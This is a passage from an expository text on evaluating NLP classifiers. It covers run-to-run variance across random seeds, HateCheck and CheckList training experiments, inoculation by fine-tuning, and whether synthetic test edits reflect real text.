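Fine-tuning usually starts some of the weights at random values and shuffles the training texts. A number called the random seed controls both. Two classifiers trained with different seeds but otherwise in the same way can have the same accuracy and still respond differently to an edit.

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the inference dataset MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples varied only between 83.6% and 84.8%.

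They then tested each run on HANS, a dataset designed to expose classifiers that rely on word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On these subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

BERT did not master these swaps in any run, since guessing would give 50% and even the best run was only modestly above that. But a tester with a single run could have reported anything from total failure to some success. The variation was also specific to certain edits, as results were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six main categories.

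The differences between runs seem to reflect different ways of solving the task. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that handled word overlap relatively well and those that failed lie in separate "basins", which are regions of possible weights where the training error is low. Weights between the two basins give a higher error.

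Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found similar instability in more models and datasets. They trained each model ten times. On a set of inference problems involving numbers, the best and worst runs differed by about 10 points, while results on ordinary test sets were stable. Adjusted for dataset size, the standard deviation on the number problems was up to 27 times that on MNLI.

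They trace most of this instability to correlations between test items. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if not. For a test with N items, the variance of accuracy between runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [ Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ]

A model tends to get similar items, such as several edits of one text, right or wrong together, so their covariances are positive. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and each run has a 50% chance of getting each item right. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 1.6 points. If the correlation between items is 0.1, it is about 16 points. Adding more sentences from the same template therefore does little to stabilise the result.

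Developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing the run or checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) with the highest accuracy on ordinary test sets. Zhou and colleagues compared scores over the course of training and found rank correlations above 0.95 between ordinary test sets, but often low correlations between ordinary and diagnostic sets.

Small differences between runs may be due to chance in which texts the test set contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two BERT models 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all texts of that kind. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs thus explained about 7% of the variance for the smaller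 model and 86% for the larger one. Chance of this kind can't explain a range as wide as the 0% to 66% on HANS.

The number of training runs to test depends on the claim. A tester describing one deployed classifier only needs to test that classifier, and to repeat the tests after retraining. A developer claiming that a training method makes classifiers more sensitive to negation has to compare several runs of the new method with several runs of the old one. These experiments used older fine-tuned models. Users of a prompted language model do not choose a seed, but they should still repeat the tests when the provider releases a new version.

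### HateCheck and training on the tests

After a test suite reveals a fault, a developer may want to train the classifier on similar examples. This has been well studied in hate speech classifiers. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a suite that tests 29 behaviours, chosen by reviewing research and interviewing people at civil society organisations. Eighteen concern kinds of hateful statement, and the other 11 concern harmless texts that a crude classifier might flag, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" and "I really can't stand cauliflower."

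A later version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that resemble slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, fine-tuned BERT on tweets and then on part of HateCheck. In separate experiments, they withheld one behaviour, one of the seven identity groups, or one of the 11 classes into which HateCheck sorts its behaviours, such as negation. They compared the results with those of models trained only on tweets:

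- **New texts for behaviours seen in training:** accuracy rose greatly.
- **Withheld identity groups:** accuracy rose significantly, and by more than for withheld behaviours. HateCheck uses the same templates for every group, so only the group's name was new.
- **Withheld behaviours:** accuracy rose significantly.
- **Withheld classes:** accuracy did not change significantly. The abstract reports a decrease, but the p-values were 0.72 and 0.17.
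- **Ordinary tweets:** performance fell significantly on a measure that gives the hateful and non-hateful labels equal weight.

Improvement on one kind of negated statement therefore carried over to another kind, but a model trained without negation tests did not improve on negation.

Some of the new errors on tweets came from patterns in HateCheck. One harmless tweet, written with a space between every letter, asked for a scholarship. After training on HateCheck, the probability the model gave the correct label fell from 98% to 1%. Unusual spelling occurs only in hateful texts in HateCheck, so the model had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of hate. HateCheck also has a higher share of hateful texts, about 69% compared with 5% to 6% of the tweets. The training procedure gave more weight to the rarer label, which should have offset some of this difference.

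In a second study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained BERT on CheckList's suites for three tasks. They also withheld whole test types, such as all invariance tests. Each published score is the harmonic mean of the test pass rate and performance on ordinary data. The table gives the approximate pass rates that these scores imply for the sentiment task.

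| Training data | Accuracy on film-review sentences | Pass rate, behaviours seen in training | Pass rate, withheld behaviours | Pass rate, withheld classes | Pass rate, withheld test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews only | 91.7% | none seen | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Film reviews, then tests | 82.3% | 100% | 91% | 80% | 55% |
| Film reviews and tests mixed | 91.3% | 97% | 91% | 71% | 59% |

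A developer who checked only behaviours seen in training would think the classifier was nearly perfect. The pass rate fell as the withheld tests became less like the training tests. For withheld test types, it was slightly lower than without training on tests. Adding film reviews to the second stage of training, or mixing them in from the start, usually protected ordinary accuracy much better than training on the tests alone.

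Of the three tasks, sentiment gave the best results. For question pairs, few training methods improved the combined score on withheld classes, and for reading comprehension none improved it significantly. In reading comprehension, ordinary fine-tuning on the tests alone cut the share of exactly correct answers on normal questions from 84.6% to 3.8%. Luz de Araujo and Roth call such outcomes degenerate solutions, because the models still passed the tests.

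Developers should still act on the faults they find. They can train on examples of a fault if they mix in ordinary data and keep whole classes of behaviour for the final test, because randomly splitting texts from the same templates is not enough.

### A gap in the data or a fault in the model

A classifier may fail a test only because its training data contained nothing like it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) introduced a way to check this. The developer trains the classifier further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, such as sentences with swapped roles, then measures its performance on fresh challenge examples and on the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

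- **The classifier now does well on both sets.** The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the behaviour once it saw examples.
- **Performance on the challenge set stays poor.** The model itself probably has a weakness, since it cannot adapt even with some exposure.
- **Performance on the original test set falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they have different proportions of each label or because one contains patterns that the other lacks.

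The HateCheck experiments used much more test data than this method requires, but their results resemble the last outcome. The different proportions of hateful texts and the link between unusual spelling and hate could both explain why performance fell on tweets.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa models that judge whether a table supports a statement. Further training on 100 to 300 edited examples improved results on edited examples whose true label had changed, but worsened results on the original test sets. The score on the edited examples alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of the training.

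Success on both sets is also ambiguous, because if the extra training examples come from the same templates as the test examples, the classifier may have learned only the templates. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports a similar suspicion about question answering, that further training had fitted a model to artefacts of the challenge set. The developer can check by adding a third test set that covers the same behaviour in an independent writer's wordings. If the classifier improves on the templates but not on the new wordings, it still has the fault.

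### Synthetic noise and real text

Synthetic edits can be much harsher than the variation in real messages. The default settings in Romanou and colleagues' experiments give each word a 50% chance of a typing error and, in another edit, put five quotation marks at each end of the question. The typing errors lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. For two large open-weight models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of errors rose, so a realistic error rate would probably lower accuracy less.

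Tests can also be too mild, because most apply one edit at a time, while real messages often combine several kinds of noise, such as typing errors, missing punctuation and stray line breaks. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to the input of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit. The order of the two edits also affected the results.

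Paraphrases by a language model may understate the effect of human rewording. Romanou and colleagues found that such paraphrases lowered the accuracy of most models only slightly, and sometimes raised it. They suggest that the paraphrasing model may have standardised the language, which would make the questions easier. A customer who rewords a complaint in anger is unlikely to standardise its language.

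Synthetic and natural test sets can differ in how much scores vary between training runs, as well as in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues divided one inference dataset into examples from real-world sources and examples written as controlled tests. After adjustment for size, the variation between runs was 1.0 to 2.4 times that on MNLI for the natural part and 2.7 to 22.7 times for the synthetic part, depending on the model. This difference is consistent with synthetic items resembling one another more closely, but the two parts also differ in content, so artificial wording may not be the only reason.

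A good score on a suite does not guarantee good performance on natural text either. In the HateCheck experiments, the same training raised scores on the suite and lowered them on tweets. Developers who chose between the two versions by suite score alone would have picked the one that did worse on tweets.

Testers can check whether their edits are realistic by comparing them with real errors. They collect messages with natural typing errors, have people correct only those errors, and run the classifier on both versions. Each pair has the same writer and content, so the difference in accuracy comes from the real errors. If artificial errors at the same rate produce a much larger difference, the edits are too harsh or of the wrong kind. The same method works for missing punctuation and stray line breaks. It is less suitable for rewording, because a real message has no single "unreworded" version.

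Natural samples also have a serious weakness, because they contain few examples of rare behaviours. One of the two tweet datasets in the HateCheck experiments has 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% are hateful. A tenth of the tweets form the test set, so it contains about 144 hateful ones. If these were spread evenly over HateCheck's 18 kinds of hateful statement, there would be eight of each, but some kinds would be more common and others might not appear at all. HateCheck has between 133 and 173 texts for each kind.

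If a test set has eight examples of one kind of statement, a classifier that misses a quarter of such statements still has a 10% chance of getting all eight right. Even if it got all eight wrong, its accuracy on the full test set would fall by only about 0.3 points. Röttger and colleagues add that hate speech datasets have systematic gaps, which a larger sample from the same source would not fill.

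A shop using the refund classifier might receive only one message in 2,000 in which the customer declines a refund. It would have to collect and search about 600,000 messages to find 300 real examples, but it could write 300 in a few days at most. It can then use the real examples it does find to check whether the synthetic ones resemble what customers write.
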